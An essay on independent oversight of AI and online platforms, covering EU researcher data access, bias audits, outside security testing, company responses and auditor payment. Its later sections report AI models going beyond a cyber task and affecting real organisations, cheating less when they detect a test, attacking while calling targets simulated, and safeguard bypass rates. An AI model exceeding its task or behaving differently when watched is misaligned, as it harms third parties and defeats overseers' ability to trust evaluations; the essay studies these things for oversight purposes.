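Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator, rather than the company, decides whether researchers get access to the company's data. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has formally designated them. Researchers can request data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate.

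The researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for many large American companies, makes the decision. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.

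The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide. More detailed rules from 2025 also provide for mediation. A platform that refuses to comply risks a fine, so a researcher whom Meta would never have invited could still obtain its data.

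Article 40 gives researchers access to data a platform already has, which can include the results of its own experiments, but doesn't oblige the platform to run an experiment that a researcher designed. A researcher could therefore learn how many people saw a false claim about voting, but might still be unable to tell whether the claim changed anyone's vote.

The law covers an AI summary inside a designated search engine as part of that service. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) cites a request in which the Commission asked six platforms and two search engines about risks from generative AI. A stand-alone chatbot, by contrast, comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation, but user numbers alone don't give researchers any rights.

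The route to confidential data opened only on 29 October 2025, so researchers have had little time to apply, receive data and publish findings about an election. A separate part of Article 40, which covers public data, has been in use for longer. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. The fine shows the Commission is willing to enforce the right of access, but a fine after an election can't recover evidence researchers needed during it.

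Outsiders therefore still need a company's invitation to study most chatbot records. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot the company ran that year with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only totals and summaries. Anthropic withheld 1.8% to 3.3% of the summaries it reviewed for each group and gave brief reasons. Those figures exclude one set of Oxford's summaries, which it removed as probably misleading. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidentiality and accuracy, but the groups were free to publish unflattering findings.

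These terms protect users well and are better than no access, but, as with the Anthropic Economic Index, outsiders could not check Claude's classifications. Each study also drew a new random sample instead of following users over time. A similar study during an election could estimate how often people ask Claude whom to vote for, but not whether they take its advice.

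## Bias: what outside tests and required audits have achieved

Bias here means that a system gives worse results to some groups of people, or to some opinions, than to others. Anyone can test a face recognition product, for example, by showing it a thousand photographs and counting its mistakes. Researchers were testing for bias years before chatbots became common, often using only the public product. New York City has since required employers to buy bias audits of their hiring software, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested their own chatbots for political bias.

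### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another. On the second collection, a product that misjudged 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of everyone else would still be about 96% accurate.

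To avoid this, Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each person's skin on a scale dermatologists use, then calculated separate error rates for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women. All three products misclassified fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. Their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

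All three companies released new versions in less than seven months. Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
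| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is fairly good evidence that naming companies got them to act. It would be stronger if anyone had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, because they may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of photograph the researchers would use, so their products may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on other pictures. The test measured how accurately the products guessed gender, but not whether anyone lost a job or went to jail because of a wrong guess.

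### The government's face recognition tests

The US standards agency, NIST, does this kind of testing continuously. Companies submit their face recognition software, and NIST runs it on photographs it holds and publishes the results under each company's name. No general law requires companies to take part. They probably do so because buyers look at the results, and some companies advertise them. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that the French company Idemia announced in 2022 that its software was the fairest of the 100 most accurate systems. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised top results in NIST's latest test of searches through large collections of photographs.

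NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the agency measures differences in face recognition errors between demographic groups. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. To study false matches, NIST sets each system's threshold so that the system wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs overall. It then compares photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. There are 50 such groups, from two sexes, five age groups and five regions. For each system, NIST publishes the lowest and highest false match rates among the groups and the ratio between them. If the lowest rate is 1 in 100,000 and the highest is 50 in 100,000, the ratio is 50.

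Differences of that size were common in NIST's first large study of the subject, published in 2019. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. Unlike most systems, some made in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the technology does not make such gaps inevitable. The current public table is dated 5 March 2025, so it would not include software submitted since then.

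The results also help show who should fix a problem. Poor photographs cause many false non-matches, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for a very tall traveller. An airport can correct that with better lighting. False matches vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, often because the developer trained the software on too few faces from some groups, so the developer has to correct those differences.

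A gap in false matches between groups grows when police search for one face among many. Suppose a system compares a photograph with 10,000 others, all of people from the same group. At 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the search has about a 26% chance of returning at least one wrong person. If the rate for another group is ten times higher, the chance is about 95%. NIST cautions that some systems do not search by making separate comparisons, so it also tests searches directly.

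This arrangement works because two photographs either show the same person or do not, and NIST can check its records to see which. NIST can also keep the photographs secret and test a fixed piece of software. Testers of a general chatbot have none of these advantages. Many questions people ask a chatbot have no agreed answer, someone has to judge its wording, and its replies can change with the company's instructions or the user's earlier conversations.

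Even for face recognition, a laboratory test covers only part of what can go wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, of people the software had misidentified. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A better test score for the software would not have made the officers check the footage. A police force may also still be using an old version of the software, a risk NIST has pointed out in its presentations.

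### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Violators can be fined. The employer or the tool's vendor picks and pays the auditor.

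The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

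An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and pooling can hide bias completely:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

An applicant from group B is half as likely as one from group A to be selected by the first employer, but the published figure shows no difference. Pooling employers' data can also make fair treatment look biased. Suppose one employer has 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B and selects half of each group, while another has 20 from group A and 80 from group B and selects a tenth of each. Each employer has a ratio of 1, but together they select 42 of 100 applicants from group A and 18 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.43. Separate figures for each employer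 would prevent both mistakes, though small employers may have too few applicants for reliable ratios.

The ratio also doesn't account for which applicants were suitable for the job. If 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are suitable, a tool that selects 40 of each has a perfect ratio but turns away at least 20 suitable women. A tool that made no mistakes would have a ratio of 0.67 for men. Equal selection rates and equal treatment of suitable applicants are different goals, and a tool can't fully meet both when the groups differ in this way. The city chose the first goal by using the impact ratio, and it had a practical reason, since employers know whom they selected but seldom know how good the rejected applicants were.

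*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit may omit data from certain periods if the omission is disclosed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits done under the law and listed unreliable data and the impact ratio among the problems other cities should avoid. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits.

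Few employers published anything to review. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The employers for which they found no audit, more than 95% of the total, did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

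The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had the power to investigate but did so poorly. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025). The city has promised improvements.

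### The companies' own tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, on five faults:

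- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the test to real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and computer code. In one outside analysis, politics made up roughly 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, up to 2% of those could be biased.

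Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political sides, such as a pair about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, the two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

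Claude did not rank first in Anthropic's test, but the conditions may still have helped it. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, including one to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without standing instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that such differences could affect the results and released the test so that others could rerun it.

To check Claude's grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two models differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a bland answer that avoided the request, while Claude marked it down. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as fair.

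### What people and journalists found

In *Measuring perceived slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 judgements. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. In a later run, described in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Grok ranked furthest left.

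Grok 4 had scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because Anthropic measured whether a model helps both sides equally when each asks for help, while Westwood and colleagues measured how its answer to an open question comes across. A model could write excellent speeches for and against the death penalty and still favour abolition whenever it is asked what the country should do.

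In June 2026 the Washington Post put questions from the same study to newer models and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of each model's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

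This order matches Anthropic's for the four companies in both tests, with Google best and OpenAI worst, although the tests used different model versions. The match is some evidence that Anthropic's ranking wasn't just self-serving. The size of the bias is much less certain, because Schaul limited answers to 30 words, which left little room to present two sides. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude.

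An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reran the test and removed its restrictions one by one. The last step dropped questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-leaning view, such as whether to conquer territory for its resources.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's conditions | About 80% | 38% |
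| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

Under stricter scoring, which also counted answers that gave both sides but preferred one, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, and the essay does not conclude that the model is neutral. The model can score about 16%, 73% or 80%, depending on which defensible choices the tester makes.

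A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports an experiment with six models and 30,990 responses. When the user claimed, in one added sentence, to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. When asked to describe a user who had said nothing about themselves, the models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic and predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer. A model's account of its own assumptions is weak evidence, but the large shift in answers suggests that an outside auditor's standard questionnaire may overstate how far left the model leans with a conservative user.

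Real users give weaker cues than that sentence does. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) studied 160 Americans who put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterms. It found that memory of earlier conversations moved answers only slightly towards the user's party.

### Who should define political bias

If 70% of voters support a policy that most specialists expect to fail, a chatbot could give both sides equal space, give more space to the majority's view, or report what the specialists think. Each answer is biased when judged by the standards behind the other two, and no further testing can show which standard is right. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is unattainable because what looks neutral from one outlook looks biased from another, but that developers can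 still move closer to it or further away. Anthropic also says that political bias has no agreed definition.

The political centre also differs between countries. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) explains that they wrote the prompts in Swedish to see whether patterns from American studies would recur. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), most models usually took positions near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok did not on migration, crime and gender. A centrist Swedish position on public healthcare, for example, could easily look left-wing to an American.

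Andrew Hall, one of the three researchers behind the perception study, argues in his newsletter, Free Systems, that companies should not grade themselves. A biased model may fail to detect its own bias, he writes, and AI graders often disagree with ordinary Americans about what is slanted. That disagreement also weakens Anthropic's check, because two AI graders can agree with each other and both differ from the public. Hall would rely on users' judgements instead, and found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers more highly. But people can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. Westwood and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions about values that facts alone can't settle, so their method would be a poor way to judge answers about vaccines.

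A more serious drawback of letting the government choose the measure is that it may choose one that favours its own views. President Trump has ordered that chatbots from companies doing business with the government be free of political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order's definition leans towards the government's position on disputed issues, such as diversity programmes. An official test built on that definition would reward chatbots for agreeing with whoever is in power.

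It seems better for several bodies to publish competing measures of political bias, along with their questions and scoring rules, so that a company can't choose the one it passes. For hiring, legislatures can reasonably choose the measure because they already decide what counts as unlawful discrimination, provided they say which kind of fairness they mean.

### Independence, obligation and enforcement

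Gender Shades shows that independent testers can sometimes change products without any legal power. Its testers chose the measure and published each company's result by name, and the companies had customers who could switch to a competitor. Job applicants have much less influence, because they don't choose an employer's software and often don't know it exists. A legal duty to audit can therefore add more in hiring than in face recognition, where companies volunteer for NIST's tests.

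New York's audit requirement depended on employers identifying themselves. The 17 potential violations the comptroller found show that a more careful regulator could have found more under the same law, but it would still have struggled with employers that disclosed nothing. The city could require vendors to list their customers. It could also send employers matched pairs of fictitious applications, as researchers have long done to detect discrimination by human recruiters. This would measure how an employer treats applicants whether or not it had posted an audit.

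OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable duty to repeat their political tests or to publish bad results. Anthropic released its test, so outsiders can rerun it on later models, but only OpenAI can repeat its estimate of political bias in real conversations.

Regulators can also punish biased use without an audit law. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched one of them, an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found more false matches in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The ban was a much stronger penalty than any in Local Law 144, but it came only after the software had wrongly flagged customers.

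## Security risks: what outside testers find and whether companies act on it

Testers check in advance whether a model could help someone shut down a hospital's network or make a biological weapon, because a penalty after the harm, like Rite Aid's, would come too late.

Security is the best argument for companies testing their own models, because a company can fix a fault before anyone else hears of it, and published details could help an attacker. Each outsider who receives an unprotected version of a model is also another person it could be stolen from. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) has studied how to manage that risk.

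Security is also the best argument for testing by outsiders, because the harm falls on people outside the company. A company earns money by releasing a model, but an attack may harm a hospital, so a company that weighed only its own losses would test less than the hospital would want. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, adds that there are far more potential testers outside a company than inside it, and that they can respond quickly to new problems.

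Anthropic favours letting a few vetted outsiders see the details. This addresses both arguments, but the public cannot directly check whether the company fixed anything.

### How outsiders test for misuse

Testers ask what a model could do without its safeguards, and whether the safeguards hold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies must report both results. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but be stopped by its safeguards. In the second case, the model could give dangerous help if someone later found a way around the safeguards.

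Testing methods have changed as models have started to work as agents. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and asked it questions. Tests of cyberattack ability now often give the model tools and a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and let it try to break in.

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes a test of this kind on AISI's hardest cyber range so far. The range has stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do,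 not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

Both models were already on sale by then, and GPT-6 Astra had been for almost three months. AISI may have told OpenAI much earlier, but the public learned of the result too late to influence either release.

The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, has published less since the administration restricted its publications in June 2026. It did take part in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, which tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how often a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack.

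CAISI also helps private firms design tests. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes Scale AI's benchmark of chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Government experts advised on its scope and question types. Scale signed the agreement that led to it in February 2025 and announced the benchmark in October 2026, so producing a new test can take longer than producing several generations of models.

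Running an existing test is much faster. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for a private biology evaluation:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
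| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested versions of the same model with different protections. The model can refuse a request, and separate programs called classifiers can block a dangerous conversation even when the model doesn't refuse. One version had no biological safeguards of either kind. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, and no sudden jump.

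The main problem was that an early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a set asking for help to evade biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests even without classifiers. Every version with the full safeguards refused them.

Other private evaluators test models after release and publish a running record of the results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. The tracker measures chemical safeguards by the chance that an attack succeeds on the first attempt, which is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

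Even success rates this low can matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon (1 − 0.943²⁰) and a 25% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. In practice, later attempts may fail for the same reasons as earlier ones, and a company that notices the pattern can close the account. The risk therefore depends partly on monitoring, which Gray Swan's measure doesn't cover.

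### How often companies respond in public

The largest attempt to check whether companies act on what outside testers find is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and searched the public record for responses.

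| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that could be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no adequate company response on record | 154 (86%) |

Each of the 211 findings had to come from a test, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible hazard under the companies' own published safety frameworks. The last condition makes the result harder for companies to dismiss, because they chose the standard. It also means the study provides little evidence about harms those frameworks leave out, such as biased hiring.

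A company's response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and credit the outside finding explicitly. Only 25 of the 179 findings received a response that met these criteria.

Governments did little better. The Belfer Center study found documents showing that governments had used 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, with binding action in only one case. Governments often respond to such findings by giving advice. In December 2026, for example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consults on its cyber ranges, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It warns all organisations that progress in AI has changed the risks they face, but it doesn't require AI companies to do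 anything.

The main weakness of the 86% figure is that a company may fix a fault without saying so. It may not want to draw attackers' attention to a fault that remains in older versions, or it may announce a general improvement without crediting anyone. The study would count either as no response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted that way, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. The study therefore shows that companies rarely leave evidence an outsider could check, but it can't show how often they act.

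Some findings may also have needed no new response. If a model can break into a well-defended network, its developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at legitimate security work. Developers usually restrict who can use the ability instead, and may already have done so. Companies also had less than four months to respond to the newest findings before the study appeared.

Unpublished findings could bias the figure either way. Some contracts let a company withdraw from a review and keep its results private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such an exit clause can reduce the public record to a statement that the review took place. Including these suppressed findings would probably make the companies look worse. The figure may also omit faults that companies fixed privately before the evaluator published anything, and including those fixes would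 make the companies look better.

### Cases in which something changed

SecureBio's test is the clearest recent example of an outside finding that changed a model. Within two weeks of SecureBio reporting the missing refusals, and before the release, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that set. The classifiers would probably have protected the public anyway, but the fix restored a second safeguard in case they failed. OpenAI might have noticed the problem without SecureBio, although the timing suggests the report prompted the change.

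The case also shows the weakness in the Belfer Center study's method. It happened too late for the study, but a similar fix in an earlier year would have counted only if OpenAI itself had described it publicly and credited SecureBio.

The evidence that outside testing has a broader effect on safeguards is weaker. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government says the time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though AISI's experts could still bypass every system they tested. It also says companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. But the companies were also working on the problem themselves, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from AISI.

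It is harder to find a release that outsiders stopped. OpenAI's halted rollout in September 2026 is better evidence for internal testing.

A test by AISI led to one of the most detailed public responses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

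AISI reported the incident in August. In October it published an investigation of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic published its own alongside it. Anthropic's response was public and clearly linked to the outside finding, but an investigation alone wouldn't meet the Belfer Center's definition because it isn't a mitigation.

The institute's own response came closer to that standard. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and review how it designs them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made all three changes by 1 October and could resume most of its work. The incident also supports the companies' argument that outside testing of dangerous abilities is itself risky.

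Other findings concern companies' procedures more than their models. For example, outside reviewers have found gaps in the systems companies use to monitor their AI internally.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable no matter who runs the test. More broadly, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

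A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave normally. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during automated audits, looking for cases where this suspicion affected the model's behaviour. It found signs of such an effect in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

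A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they often cheated, then added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

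When a model recognises that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated, but one that fails may have held back. Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses or cheats, are affected more, because good conduct in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

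In replays of the AISI incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

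### What would settle whether findings matter

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs similar formal procedures for access, response, correction, verification and follow-up. American drug inspectors, for example, list the faults they find at a factory, and the company normally has 15 working days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the regulator can publish a warning letter, and it closes the case only after checking the corrections.

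Lawmakers could require AI companies to respond to outside testers' findings without forcing them to act on those findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make anyone follow its advice. The Secretary of Transportation still has 90 days to answer each recommendation the board sends to the department, and must explain any refusal. A similar rule for AI companies wouldn't require lawmakers to decide in advance which faults should block a release. The deadline would have to be shorter, since a company may replace a model within 90 days.

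A company's reply to testers doesn't prove that it acted on their findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company document what it did and why, and that the verifier then retest the system. The retest should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, because a better score might otherwise mean only that the model had learned to recognize the test.

The results could go into a public register. The entry for each serious finding would give the date, the model, the general type of risk, the company's response and the result of the retest. The CVE list has done something similar for software security since 1999, giving each publicly known flaw a number and a short description. A company can fix a fault for every user at once if the model runs on its own computers, so there is little reason to keep those entries secret for long. Companies can't recall a model that people have already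 downloaded, so for those models, and for the most dangerous biological findings, the register could publish only totals.

Outsiders can already detect some unannounced changes by repeating the same test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. For models that are still available, repeated tests could also show how many of the 154 faults in the Belfer Center study have disappeared, but not why they disappeared.

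To tell whether outside testing led a company to fix a fault, a researcher would need to know whether the company had already found it. Each company could give a public institute a sealed, dated list of known faults before the outside testers report. Suppose the testers then find 40 faults, 25 of them on the list, and the company fixes 20 of those 25 and 12 of the other 15. The company might have fixed the 20 anyway, so the 12 are much better evidence that outside testing led to fixes, especially if similar faults that nobody reports tend to stay unfixed.

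## Who should pay for independent measurement?

An outside evaluator that reports a serious fault in a company's AI model may lose the company's next contract. A small calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Let *F* be the value of the future work, and *p* the probability that reporting bad news costs the evaluator that work. If the evaluator hides the fault, someone may find out, with probability *d*, and the evaluator then loses *L* in fines, clients and reputation. Reporting the fault costs *pF* on average and hiding it costs *dL*, so honesty pays when

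*dL* ≥ *pF*.

Suppose an evaluator's future work is worth $2 million and reporting bad news has a 50% chance (*p*) of ending it. Honesty then costs the evaluator $1 million on average. If a hidden fault has a 10% chance of coming to light, the loss from being caught (*L*) must reach $10 million before honesty pays, which may be more than a small evaluator has to lose. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve the required loss to $5 million. If a third party assigns the work regardless of the findings, *p* falls to zero, and any real chance of discovery is enough to make honesty pay.

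OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or computing credits, and that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. California's SB 813 sets a similar condition on payments to independent verification organisations. These rules protect an assessor's fee for the current job, but they don't stop a company from hiring someone else for the next one.

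An evaluator that takes no money can face the same pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that access to future models depends on good relations with the developer, so evaluators may avoid findings that could end that access. The bias can also be unintentional. Some psychologists argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Higher penalties would do little to deter an evaluator who sincerely believes the favourable interpretation.

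### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. The factories used to choose their own auditors and pay them about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing the required samples cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

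Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly split 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size and left one under the old rules for two years. For the other group, they made four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
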